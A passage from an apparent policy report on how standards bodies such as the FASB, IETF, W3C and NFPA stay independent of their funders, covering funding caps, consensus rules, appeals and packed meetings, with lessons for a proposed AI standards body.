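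House and Senate negotiators removed the provision from their final compromise, and the House left it out of the following year's bill. The FASB's chair, Richard Jones, had declined to speculate about whether the board would withdraw the rule under serious pressure, but told reporters that it was issued and effective and companies would apply it in their accounts for 2025. The FASB's spokesperson said that lawmakers had not recently made a formal request to withdraw it, CFO Dive reported.

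The FASB stayed independent by the four questions in the previous section, because the board had a position before the threat and kept it. It is less clear how much the compulsory fee helped, since Congress dropped the provision before the FASB had to choose between the rule and the money. Companies had also begun preparing the disclosures by then, which made the dispute somewhat less urgent. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, thought the last comparable fight was the one in Congress over stock options in the early 2000s, but called this threat "unprecedented".

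The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, is an example of what can happen when a government uses its control over a fee. It is also funded by a compulsory charge under section 109, and the SEC must approve its budget and fee. For 2026 the SEC cut the budget by 9.4% and the fee by 18.4%, and some observers suspected that the aim was to weaken enforcement. The White House budget office also subjects the PCAOB to sequestration, the automatic federal spending cuts that Congress legislated in 2011, although companies and brokers supply the money. In 2026 that meant a reduction of 5.7%, or $20.6 million, which the board could offset with money held back the year before, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*.

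A compulsory fee shifts control over a standards body's funding from the firms that pay to the government. This is usually a good arrangement when the danger is a firm with a grievance, but a poor one when the firms have allies in government.

### Many payers at W3C

No law requires firms to pay dues to W3C, which relies instead on having many paying members. Its top rate of $77,000 a year is less than 1% of its dues income. The scale also caps each member's dues in dollar terms, since no member can choose to pay more than the top rate. W3C's *Fee History* records a similar scale from the start of the 2000s, with a full rate of $57,500 for companies with revenue of $50 million or more and a tenth of that for everyone else.

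W3C's flat top rate brings in less money than a fee proportional to revenue would. But if dues kept rising with revenue, a handful of technology companies would supply most of the budget, and W3C would have to worry about losing them.

A group of members could have more leverage than a single one. Fifty-three companies paying $77,000 each would account for half of W3C's dues but only about a sixth of its membership. They would find it difficult to agree on a threat, and harder still to keep the agreement secret, but members with a common grievance could each decline to renew without coordinating.

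### Endowments and money from elsewhere

The IETF would fail any ordinary cap on a single funder's share. The Internet Society's $7.3 million in cash made up 54% of its 2025 budget. Few people worry about this dependence, because the Internet Society gets its money from .org addresses and makes no routers, browsers or other products that an IETF standard could damage. Corporate sponsors provide about 12% of the IETF's budget. If they all left at once over a decision on encryption, the IETF could carry on with smaller meetings.

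The agreement also runs until March 2029, so ISOC cannot punish a decision made this spring by withdrawing the funding. IETF's *ISOC extends financial support to 2029* puts the extension at $25.2 million for 2027 to 2029, an average of $8.4 million a year.

A standards body that relies on a single source of money risks losing it. In 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the .org operator, Public Interest Registry, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion, which would have replaced yearly payments with an endowment. Charities that use .org addresses objected, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, refused its consent in April 2020. The IETF had no vote on the sale, which would have changed where most of its money came from.

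An endowment of its own would remove that risk but would have to be very large. The IETF (2025) assumed a 2.7% return on its investments in its draft budget for 2026. At that rate, replacing $7.3 million a year requires about $270 million, before allowing for inflation. In the first eleven months of 2025, the Internet Society added $1.2 million to the IETF's endowment and other donors gave $114,264, less than half of what the IETF had budgeted from them. Reaching $270 million would take about two hundred years of such gifts, ignoring the growth of the fund.

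Sales are a more practical source of funding. In 2002 publications supplied more than half of the FASB's revenue, according to Volcker, who hoped that sales could eventually cover the IASB's costs. Buyers of an accounting manual are mostly the firms that must follow it, but they need it whether or not they like a particular rule, so they can't easily threaten to stop buying it. The plan failed when the European Union, which intended to put the IASB's standards into European law, objected to making companies pay to read the law. The IASB still earned £14.39 million, mostly from licences, subscriptions and services, according to recent IFRS Foundation figures. It received £23.17 million in contributions, so earned income was about 38% of the total. Any standards body that sells its standards faces the same problem, because charging for access becomes harder to justify as a standard gains legal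 force.

### Fines at FINRA

FINRA's fees are compulsory for any broker that wants to stay in business, so no single broker can threaten its budget. But if FINRA paid salaries out of fines, its staff would have a reason to find violations when money was short, and their judgments about whether a broker broke a rule would depend partly on FINRA's finances.

FINRA covers fines in its Financial Guiding Principles. It sets no target for fines, budgets as if it will collect none, and says it does not base pay on them. It keeps fines in a separate account. The Board of Governors or its Finance Committee must approve any spending from that account, which is allowed only for listed purposes, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Budget Summary* (2025). The list in FINRA's *Interim Report on Use of Fine Monies* includes investor education, staff training, projects that new laws require, and topping up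 reserves that have fallen too low.

FINRA collected a modest $59.8 million in fines in 2024, about 4% of the $1,461 million in operating revenue projected for 2025 on its *Annual Reports* page. It also spent $89.3 million on purposes that qualified for fine money, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Reports on the Use of Fines Imposed on Member Firms*, and covered the difference from reserves and surplus.

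Those two numbers suggest that the list of purposes is the weaker half of the rule, because fines spent on listed projects still save members fees. FINRA had $89.3 million of eligible projects, more than enough to absorb every dollar of fines. Without the fines, it would have drawn another $59.8 million from its reserves, which members would eventually have had to refill through fees. FINRA also refuses to budget for fines or link pay to them, and this is the stronger half because it leaves the person deciding a case with nothing to gain from a larger penalty. Outsiders can check the budget, but they have to take FINRA's word about how its managers set pay.

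### The arithmetic of a cap

If *n* firms provide all of a standards body's funding, the largest share must be at least 1/*n*. A 25% cap on any one firm's share therefore requires at least four payers, and a 10% cap requires at least ten. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone paid for their planned body, it could not meet a 25% cap, because even an equal split would give each of them a 33.3% share.

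If outsiders supplied a share *u* of the income and the three labs split the rest equally, each lab would pay (1 − *u*)/3, which would meet a 25% cap once *u* reached 25%. The rule would also have to define a payer. Google is a large investor in Anthropic, and if the cap counted affiliated firms as one payer, there would be only two payers and outsiders would have to supply at least half of the income.

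The reason to care about the largest share is what happens when that payer leaves. Let *B* be the yearly budget, *R* the reserves and *s* the share that the departing firm used to pay. If the body keeps spending as before, it loses *sB* a year and its reserves last *R*/(*sB*) years. Take a budget of $30 million and reserves of $15 million, enough for six months of spending:

| Equal payers | Largest share | Yearly loss if one leaves | Reserves last if one leaves | Reserves last if all leave |
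|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | $10 million | 18 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 25% | $7.5 million | 2 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 10% | $3 million | 5 years | 6 months |
| 100 | 1% | $0.3 million | 50 years | 6 months |

A standards body funded by ten firms instead of three has more than three times as long to replace a firm that leaves, and one funded by a hundred hardly needs to replace it.

When a payer leaves, the remaining payers could cover the gap. If one of three equal payers left, the other two would each have to pay 50% more, whereas if one of ten left, the other nine would each pay about 11% more. A cap on each firm's share of the money received can get in the way. If four firms pay 25% each and one leaves, each of the other three now provides a third of the body's income and breaches any cap below that, even though none has paid more. It would be safer to measure the cap against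 the approved budget and allow a year or two to find a new payer.

The last column of the table is the same in every row because a cap does not reduce industry-wide pressure. If all the payers stop paying, the body can keep running for six months, whether it had three payers or a hundred. The IFRS Foundation is a little better placed, with reserves of £49 million, about nine months of its spending (IFRS Foundation, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

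Two changes would lengthen the periods in that column. The first is a notice period, which would require every firm to commit its money two years ahead. The Internet Society commits its money to the IETF even further ahead than that. With two years' notice, a joint walkout would not reduce income for two years, and the reserves would start to run down only then. Firms would have to sign before they knew which judgments they would dislike, which is also when they are most likely to agree.

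The other change is to cap the total paid by the whole class of payers, as well as the amount each member pays. The British accounting board that Tweedie chaired before the IASB was funded in roughly this way. The government paid a third of its costs, the accountants' professional institutes paid a third, and the City of London, London's financial district, paid the rest, half of it through the Bank of England. If every accountant in the country had objected to a standard and stopped paying, two-thirds of the money would have remained. Tweedie told the senators of numerous clashes with Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, and said there was "never any threat to withdraw the money". An AI body that wanted the same protection would need payers outside the labs to supply about two-thirds of its budget.

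## Individual participation and member votes at the IETF and W3C

Funding rules limit the influence a firm can gain by withholding money. A firm can also try to win a technical argument from inside, by sending more engineers than its rivals or getting its employees into the posts that settle disputes. The IETF gives firms no formal standing, while W3C gives each member one vote regardless of how much it pays.

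### How the IETF reaches a decision

A new protocol starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can write and post. The chairs of a working group ask its mailing list whether the group should adopt the draft. If the chairs judge that it should, the group revises the text, sometimes for years, until the chairs issue a "last call" for objections. The area director responsible for the group then reviews the document, and a last call goes out to the whole IETF. Finally, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the area directors and the IETF's chair, decides whether to publish.

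IETF participants speak for themselves at every stage, though they must disclose any relevant patents they know of. Employers may still influence what their engineers say, but because participants speak as individuals, an argument repeated by fifty employees of one company counts as one argument.

In RFC 7282, *On Consensus*, the IETF's guide to rough consensus, Resnick (2014) complained that chairs were treating a show of support as a vote, and that groups were accepting horrible compromises to satisfy everyone's pet peeve. A group has rough consensus when it has dealt with every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. Suppose a hundred engineers favour a message format and five object that it will crash older routers. The chairs can't declare consensus on the numbers alone. Someone has to show that the routers won't crash, or the group has to weigh the problem and decide that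 it can live with it. If instead five regular participants have answered every technical point and a hundred newcomers arrive to say no without giving a reason, the chairs may still find rough consensus in favour.

At IETF meetings, chairs often ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support roughly without a headcount. Resnick objected to chairs who used a hum to end discussion, because he wanted it to prompt people to discuss why they disagreed.

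Deciding by consensus instead of counting votes makes a working group hard to pack, but it gives the chairs a great deal of discretion. They decide which objections the group has answered, and there is no vote count to check their judgment against. Much therefore depends on who appoints them and who can overrule them.

### Choosing leaders and overruling them

Area directors appoint working group chairs. A nominating committee (NomCom) chooses the area directors under rules in RFC 8713. The head of the Internet Society appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote. The ten voting members are chosen at random from volunteers, in a draw that uses public sources of randomness announced in advance so that anyone can repeat it. The committee reviews each open post and, as the IETF puts it, picks either the incumbent or "a superior candidate". A separate body must confirm the choice.

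Volunteers for the IETF's Nominating Committee must know how the organization works. Originally, they had to have attended three of the last five meetings. RFC 9389 later set out other ways to qualify, such as recent service as a chair. Meetings are expensive to attend, so a large company can qualify many more volunteers than a university can. The IETF therefore allows no more than two voting members with the same primary affiliation.

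If one company supplied 30% of a large pool of volunteers, a draw without the limit would, by a rough calculation, give it three or more of the ten seats about 62% of the time and a majority about 5% of the time. With the limit, it can never have more than two seats, and any majority must include people from at least three employers. The rule is still in force. *Composition and Comportment of the IETF Nominating Committee* (Knodel, July 2026) proposed extending it so that the voting members could not all be of the same gender.

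The limit relies on the affiliation that volunteers declare, which may not reveal a consultant's main client. It also covers only the committee, and the rules set no similar quota for the area directors or working group chairs chosen indirectly through it.

Anyone who thinks a group has gone wrong can appeal under RFC 2026. A complaint goes first to the working group's chairs, then to the area director, then to the full IESG, and last to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the IETF's technical direction and procedures. The appellant has two months to challenge each decision. The IAB can annul an IESG decision but can't substitute its own approval of a standard. Only a claim that the rules themselves are unfair can go further, to the Internet Society's trustees. Everyone who hears an ordinary appeal is therefore an IETF leader, and the NomCom picks most of these leaders.

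### Commercial interests and delay

Economist Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) studies the IETF from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was becoming a business and the IETF was taking longer and longer to finish its standards. In his model, all committee participants want a good standard, but each also gains privately if the committee picks a technology that suits them. A consensus rule lets participants hold out, and they do so for longer when their private gains are larger.

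Simcoe measured commercial interest in each IETF working group by the share of its email traffic that came from commercial addresses. He compared standards with documents that the IETF published without endorsing them as standards, which went through much of the same process but gave firms less to fight over. As groups became more commercial, the slowdown was concentrated in standards. Harder technology or overworked editors should have slowed both kinds of document equally, so Simcoe attributed a substantial part of the slowdown to conflict over who would gain.

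An email address is a crude guide to someone's interests, since some professors consult for firms and some employees post from private accounts. A more important limit is that Simcoe measured how long committees took. A committee may be slow because nobody can impose a result, so his findings are consistent with the IETF resisting pressure from single members but working more slowly as a result.

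Publication times for RFCs more than doubled between 2001 and 2020, according to McQuistin and colleagues' *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021), which analysed 2.4 million emails and 8,711 RFCs by 4,512 authors. Cisco was the most common employer among RFC authors for most of the period, while Huawei and Google became much more prominent. No company came close to writing most of the documents, but the author lists still include far more vendors of equipment and services than users of them. Working groups can therefore be fairly well protected from any one firm's influence but still exposed to a view that most vendors share.

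### Refusing to design for wiretaps

The IETF's best-known refusal concerned wiretapping. American law required telephone companies to make their networks tappable by the police, and engineers working on internet telephony asked whether the IETF's protocols should include the same capability. Equipment makers had an interest in a common design because they would have to sell to companies bound by that law. The IESG opened a mailing list for the question in October 1999, and participants debated it at a meeting in Washington the following month.

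In RFC 2804, published in May 2000, the IESG and IAB declined to consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. They defined wiretapping as delivering a communication to a third party without the knowledge of the sender or any recipient, when the sender expected it to stay private and the third party had deliberately targeted it. They argued that an international body is the wrong place to implement wiretapping laws because these laws differ between countries. They also argued that an interception feature makes a protocol more complex, and complex protocols are harder to secure.

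The IETF refused to build wiretapping into its standards but took no moral position on it, and it encouraged companies to publish their interception methods so that others could look for flaws. Cisco did so in 2004, in an RFC that was not endorsed as a standard. Cisco's routers could still be tapped, so the refusal did more to keep interception out of the IETF's specifications than to protect calls. A later case supported the IETF's technical argument that interception features weaken security. In February 2006 the Greek government announced that intruders had used the interception features in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people.

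### Banks and TLS 1.3

RFC 2804 became an argument in a longer dispute over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In older versions, a browser could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's long-term public key, so anyone with the matching private key could decrypt a recording of the connection, even years later. Banks copied their servers' private keys to monitoring devices in their data centres, which read the traffic to find faults, detect fraud and satisfy regulators.

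The TLS working group decided in 2014 to remove this method from the new version, TLS 1.3. Each connection would instead use a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which the two sides combine temporary keys into a shared secret and then discard the keys. Someone who stole the server's long-term key could no longer use it to decrypt old recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, also made the banks' monitoring devices useless.

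In September 2016 BITS, the technology arm of a trade association for large American financial firms, wrote to the group asking it to keep the old method. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson refused and told BITS that its request came very late in the process. Supporters tried again in July 2017 with a draft under which a server would reuse one Diffie–Hellman key and share it with its monitoring devices. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Russ Housley, a former chair of the IETF, were among those who co-wrote it. Opponents replied that a browser could not know that a third party was able to read the connection, which came close to the definition in RFC 2804. A hum at that month's meeting in Prague showed that the room was divided.

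A later draft by Housley and Ralph Droms met that objection by requiring the browser to opt in. Critics then worried that powerful servers or governments could refuse to connect to browsers that didn't. At the London meeting in March 2018, the chairs again found no consensus to take up the work, and the IESG approved TLS 1.3 without it.

The backers also had another forum in ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members are mainly companies and which can settle disagreements by weighted vote. In October 2018 ETSI published a variant called eTLS, built on the reusable Diffie–Hellman key that the IETF group had declined to adopt. After the IETF objected that the name would confuse people, ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised against using it, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists its lack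 of forward secrecy as a flaw.

| | IETF | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone, as an individual | Mainly member organisations |
| What the proposal needed | Rough consensus in a group that included browser makers and academic cryptographers | Agreement among members, with weighted voting available |
| Result | No adoption in 2017 or 2018 | Published in October 2018 |

The IETF's independence held on the four questions. The group kept the position it had held before the banks wrote. But the banks' request was a milder test than it looks, because banks pay little towards the IETF and few had taken part in the earlier years of work on TLS 1.3. Browser makers and large web companies, whose engineers did much of that work, did not need the old method, and a request they all supported would have been a harder test.

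What followed at ETSI is a case of the forum shopping that Lerner and Tirole modelled, but here users mostly can't respond to a weak standard by refusing to use it. A firm could adopt ETSI's variant by changing only its own servers. Those servers work with ordinary TLS 1.3 browsers, and visitors would normally see nothing unusual.

### Post-quantum keys in TLS

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman exchange in TLS 1.3, and someone recording traffic today could decrypt it once such a machine exists. Engineers have therefore started to use ML-KEM, which is based on mathematical problems about lattices and which the US standards agency NIST standardised in August 2024. Since 2025, the TLS group has been divided over whether the IETF should also publish a way to use ML-KEM alone.

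The alternative is a *hybrid*, which combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve exchange so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids are not controversial. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (RFC 10024), by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, specifies three of them, and the IETF has published it as a proposed standard. The disputed document, which covers "pure" ML-KEM, would be an informational RFC. The official registry would mark its methods "Recommended: N", meaning that the IETF makes no statement about whether they are suitable.

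Supporters argue that some buyers, especially governments and firms that follow NIST's rules, want ML-KEM alone, and that one method is simpler to build and maintain than two. Apon (2026) told the group that a significant community of vendors wanted the option for specific systems and that many had not realised it was in danger. Apon planned to alert them and denied trying to "ballot-stuff". Products that use pure ML-KEM already exist, so Dukhovni (2026) wrote in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the purpose of publishing was to give their makers a stable specification.

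Opponents worry that ML-KEM's mathematics is younger than that of elliptic curves, and that an unexpected weakness would expose every recorded session that relied on it alone, though none of them says it is broken. According to *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026), the extra protection adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. Opponents also expect buyers to see an RFC number and ignore the "N". The most persistent opponent is Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed the elliptic curve used in the most common hybrid and worked on a lattice method that competed with ML-KEM at NIST. He therefore has a professional stake in the outcome, as do the vendors.

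The adoption call in April 2025 drew 30 people, of whom 23 were in favour, 6 were against and 1 was ambivalent. The chairs declared consensus on 15 April, and Bernstein complained the same day. The draft's author, Deirdre Connolly, is also a chair of the working group, but her two co-chairs ran the call. Bernstein's complaints then went through every stage of the appeals process:

| Date | Decision-maker | Result |
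|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Paul Wouters, the responsible area director | Declined to process the complaint because of its form |
| 1 October 2025 | IESG | Denied the appeal and told Bernstein to refile |
| 31 October 2025 | IESG | Asked Wouters to judge the adoption call on its merits |
| November 2025 | Wouters | Agreed with the chairs that there was rough consensus |
| 8 January 2026 | IAB | Declined to act |
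| 30 June 2026 | IAB | Denied a further appeal |

Procedural questions took up most of the first seven months. The complaint said that Bernstein had not given the IETF certain rights to reuse the text, and Wouters also objected that Bernstein's email account asked some senders to agree to a possible charge of $250. IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) rejected the email account as a reason to refuse a complaint but upheld the request to clear up the rights. It also confirmed that leaders may discuss appeals in private as long as they publish the decision and their reasons.

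In its second response, the IESG (2025) recognised that nobody had yet answered the central question of whether the chairs had called consensus correctly. It gave that question to Wouters, the area director who had refused the complaint, although he had stood aside while the IESG considered the appeal. The IAB (2026) found that RFC 2026 lets area directors and the IESG define their own appeal procedures. Roman Danyliw, the IETF chair and an IAB member, recused himself.

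Danyliw accepted another appeal for processing in January 2026 (*Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*), and it reached the IAB in April. The IAB again refused to overturn the result, but it noted that the area director's first description of the adoption call did not accurately reflect the record. Critics quoted this remark so widely that the IAB issued a clarification, which Wouters reposted in July (*NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, 2026). The IAB explained that a more precise account had followed and that its remark was not a finding of bad faith. By then the group had a different area director.

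The working group had trouble agreeing to publish the draft. The chairs found no consensus after the first last call (*WG Last Call*, 2025). A second followed early in 2026, and Lee counted 22 people against and 21 in favour, although the chairs published no tally. In the third, which ran from 24 June to 8 July, the chairs asked directly whether the group should publish a document on standalone ML-KEM, and promised to stop discussing the draft if the answer was no (IETF, *WG Last Call*, 2026).

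Campaigners on mailing lists outside the IETF urged people to join and object. RFC 7282 tells chairs to discount this kind of influx of outsiders, and one reply in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* pointed out that the chairs were free to ignore dozens of people who had never worked in the group. Co-chair Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. The chairs also cited requests from other standards bodies, including the group behind Wi-Fi, for a stable document to reference.

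Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked hours later for the numbers and the method. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs did "not intend to release any further detailed analysis". Ivezic, a security consultant, thought the group had reached a defensible answer but criticized the chairs for giving a fraction that nobody could reproduce.

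That criticism is fair. RFC 7282 suggests that the chairs could instead have published a list of the main objections with the group's answer to each, which would have let outsiders check the judgment without turning it into a vote. Some of the material for such a list existed. Muhammad Usama Sardar, an earlier critic, said that a revised draft had resolved his technical objections. But the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote two days before the call closed that nobody had addressed any of hers.

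The dispute remains open when judged by the four questions. The group moved towards what some vendors and government buyers wanted, going from no consensus in December to consensus in July. Outsiders can confirm the chairs' reason for publishing, because the requests from other standards bodies are on file. Their reason for thinking that the objections had been answered is much harder to check. The funders were also divided, since some of the opponents worked for technology firms too. The appeals cannot settle the dispute because they mostly tested whether leaders had stayed within their discretion, which the rules make very wide.

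On 30 July the IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. The editor's copy of *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) was still a draft in September. A related document passed more easily. On 8 July the IESG approved the use of ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature method, without a hybrid partner (IESG, *Document Action*, 2026). Bernstein named 14 people who had objected to both drafts, but the risk is smaller for signatures because a signature only has to resist forgery at the moment of connection, and breaking it later doesn't reveal old traffic.

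New research has since sharpened the disagreement. Anthropic published work on attacking lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026. *iroh, the NSA and PQC* (dig, 2026) reports that the attack needs a quantum computer and is far too expensive to use against the standard versions. Two days later, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some deployed cryptography. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government had not said which algorithms were affected. A weakness in elliptic curves would make the older half of a hybrid less useful, while one in lattices would vindicate the opponents of pure ML-KEM. Engineers who don't know which is weak have a good reason to keep both halves.

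### How W3C reaches a decision

W3C's working groups also try to reach consensus, but member organisations have formal powers that IETF participants lack. Each member appoints one representative to an Advisory Committee. The committee reviews finished specifications and proposed charters, which set out what a group may work on. It also elects most of the people on the Advisory Board, which deals with strategy and process, and the Technical Architecture Group. A member organisation normally has no more than one person on each of these bodies. Each member has one vote in the committee, regardless of its size.

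Even so, most decisions don't depend on a vote count. W3C's *Call for wide review* (2025) notes that the committee's reviews are "technically not votes". A member who opposes a decision can file a *formal objection*, which someone has to answer before the work goes ahead. W3C's guidance distinguishes resolving an objection, which means finding a solution that nobody objects to, from deciding it, which means upholding or overruling it.

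For most of W3C's history, Tim Berners-Lee, as Director, had the final say on formal objections, although staff had long handled much of the routine work in his name. In 2023, W3C gave this power to a Council made up of the Advisory Board, the Technical Architecture Group and the chief executive (W3C, 2023). Decisions no longer depended on one person's judgment and availability. The change also gave members more influence over decisions, since they elect most of the Council and employ many of the people on it.

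W3C had already tried the arrangement for about two years, and its debrief covered conflicts of interest, slow progress and dominant voices. W3C (2023) blamed the delays partly on the work of becoming an independent legal entity at the same time. W3C's *process cg update* describes further changes proposed for 2025. Members of the two elected bodies could discuss objections to their own decisions but could not vote on them. Five or more representatives could also seek an appeal if staff refused to start work on a charter, which addresses the problem of subjects that never reach the agenda.

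The Council publishes its reports. The W3C list shows that it overruled an objection to citing an ISO standard on digital driving licences in a specification for digital credentials. W3C's *Formal Objection (Proposed Statement review)* (2025) records that the Council unanimously dismissed an objection from a member who wanted W3C's vision statement to say more about open, neutral standards. Both cases had lower commercial stakes than the two disputes that tested W3C most, which began under Berners-Lee.

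### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film studios require streaming services to use digital rights management (DRM), software that stops viewers copying a film. Browsers used to run it through plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight. In 2012 engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for a web page to communicate with a decryption module in the browser. W3C would specify the connection, but the module would stay secret and proprietary.

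EFF joined W3C to oppose the plan. Its main concern was section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which someone who breaks DRM can be sued even if they copy nothing illegally. This threatens security researchers who look for flaws in the modules. When it became clear that the work would continue, EFF proposed a compromise in which members would promise not to use such laws against people who had broken no other law. Several members supported the promise, but companies with an interest in DRM would not agree to make it a condition of the work.

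Berners-Lee overruled the objections in July 2017. He argued that DRM would exist with or without W3C and that a standard interface would be better for privacy, security and disabled users than plug-ins. EFF gathered support from the 5% of members needed for an appeal, the first in W3C's history. In the vote, 108 members backed the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. That was 58% of the votes cast, or 65% excluding abstentions. Fewer than half of the members voted, and W3C announced the totals but not how each member voted. It published EME as a standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

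Because each member had one vote, the largest companies could not win simply by paying more. They still won, because most members who took part either agreed with them or preferred not to force a fight. By then the four main browser makers had also shipped EME, so a defeat at W3C would have removed W3C's endorsement but changed little else.

The four questions do not lead to a clear verdict on EME itself, because W3C had accepted the work in principle years earlier and had no contrary technical position to abandon. The refusal of the promise is more troubling. The promise would have protected people who published technical judgments about a module's security that members disliked, but W3C left that protection to each company's goodwill.

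### Do Not Track

The second dispute ended without a standard. In December 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed a browser setting that would tell websites not to track the user. W3C formed a working group in September 2011 with browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates. The signal, a short line that the browser sends with each request, was trivial to design, but the group struggled to agree on what a site that received it had to do.

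Advertisers wanted to stop showing targeted advertisements to people who sent the signal but keep collecting much of the data, while privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default, and advertisers replied that a default did not express anyone's choice. In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the industry's proposal as the basis for the standard. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, left at the end of that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the main trade associations, withdrew in September.

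Those who remained completed a technical specification, but hardly any sites acted on it. W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment and no sign that browsers, advertisers or others planned to support the specification. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards because sites could use the signal to help recognise users.

The chairs' 2013 ruling is evidence of independence, since they rejected the text that the advertisers, the best-organised commercial bloc, wanted. The ruling made little difference because the advertisers could leave, and the standard could not work without their consent. Consensus rules favour whoever is content with the status quo, so the lack of consensus on tracking allowed it to continue. In the TLS dispute, the same rules kept the secure design in place because the banks needed the group to act.

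A similar signal, the Global Privacy Control, has done better with a law behind it. Privacy advocates and some browser makers launched it in 2020, and California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat it as a valid request not to sell the user's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay the state $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal.

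## Packed meetings and the rules against them

W3C gives each firm one vote however many engineers it employs, and the IETF gives an argument no extra weight when several colleagues make it. Many other standards bodies count votes by person, so a firm that is losing the argument can recruit voters. *Packing* means enrolling people in a body mainly so that they will vote as their sponsor wishes. It is one way to achieve *dominance*, in which one firm or interest group controls a committee's outcome through numbers, money or offices held. A firm can dominate a committee without packing it, for instance by employing most of the specialists in a narrow field.

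The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write formal US standards, and its rules are the usual American model. ANSI (2025) defines dominance as influence gained through "superior leverage, strength, or representation" that keeps other viewpoints from getting fair consideration. Outnumbering other interests therefore doesn't breach the rule by itself. A complainant must also show that the committee treated other viewpoints unfairly, which is much harder to prove. Nobody has to test for dominance until an affected party complains in writing.

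The Academy Standards Board writes standards for forensic science. An appeal to ANSI alleged that one stakeholder group dominated the board's committee on document examination. In *ASB Response* (2026), the board replied that two appeal panels had already upheld its position and that the scope of such an appeal was limited.

ANSI also requires balance. An organisation sorts committee members into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Under the traditional test, no category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. If a committee falls short, the organisation must try to recruit from the missing categories. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) point out in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that balance has no generally accepted definition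 and that bodies apply it very differently. In *Balance and Standardization*, they found that balance rules came from standards bodies' desire for broad acceptance of their work, not from antitrust law. That may help to explain why many bodies take a member's declared category at face value.

### Getting round a category limit

Suppose a committee of 12 writes a safety standard for encryption chips and needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, to approve anything. Chip makers may hold four seats at most. The committee has the following members:

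| Seats | Declared category | Who owns or pays them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Producer | Chip makers |
| 2 | User | Payment companies that chip makers own |
| 2 | User | Independent hospitals |
| 2 | General interest | Consultants whose fees and travel chip makers pay |
| 2 | General interest | Universities |

The chip makers formally hold a third of the seats, but they can count on eight votes, which is enough to pass a weak security test even if everyone else objects.

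Blocking a strict test is even easier. If only the four declared chip makers oppose it, the other eight members have exactly the two-thirds majority needed to approve it. If one consultant joins the chip makers, support falls to seven of 12, or 58%, and the test fails. Because the rules let industry hold one-third of the seats, a single mislabelled member is enough to give it a veto.

### Steel against plastic, 1980

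The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code. By the late 1980s, 25 US states had adopted the code word for word, and 19 more had adopted it with only minor changes. In the dispute that led to *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, Indian Head wanted the 1981 edition to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Nearly all conduit at the time was steel.

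At the NFPA, a professional panel considered each proposal, and the members who came to the annual meeting then accepted or rejected it by simple majority. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, after the panel approved plastic conduit, Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests signed up 230 new members to vote against it. Allied alone recruited 155 people, including employees from divisions that sold nothing electrical and the wife of a sales director. Together, the steel interests spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance, or about $435 each. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting, where group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them where to sit and when to vote.

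The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members present supported it by 390 to 164, or 70%. Low attendance reduced the number of recruits needed to defeat it. The NFPA had more than 31,500 members, but only about 2.5% of them voted, so recruits who made up less than 1% of the membership cast 29% of the votes.

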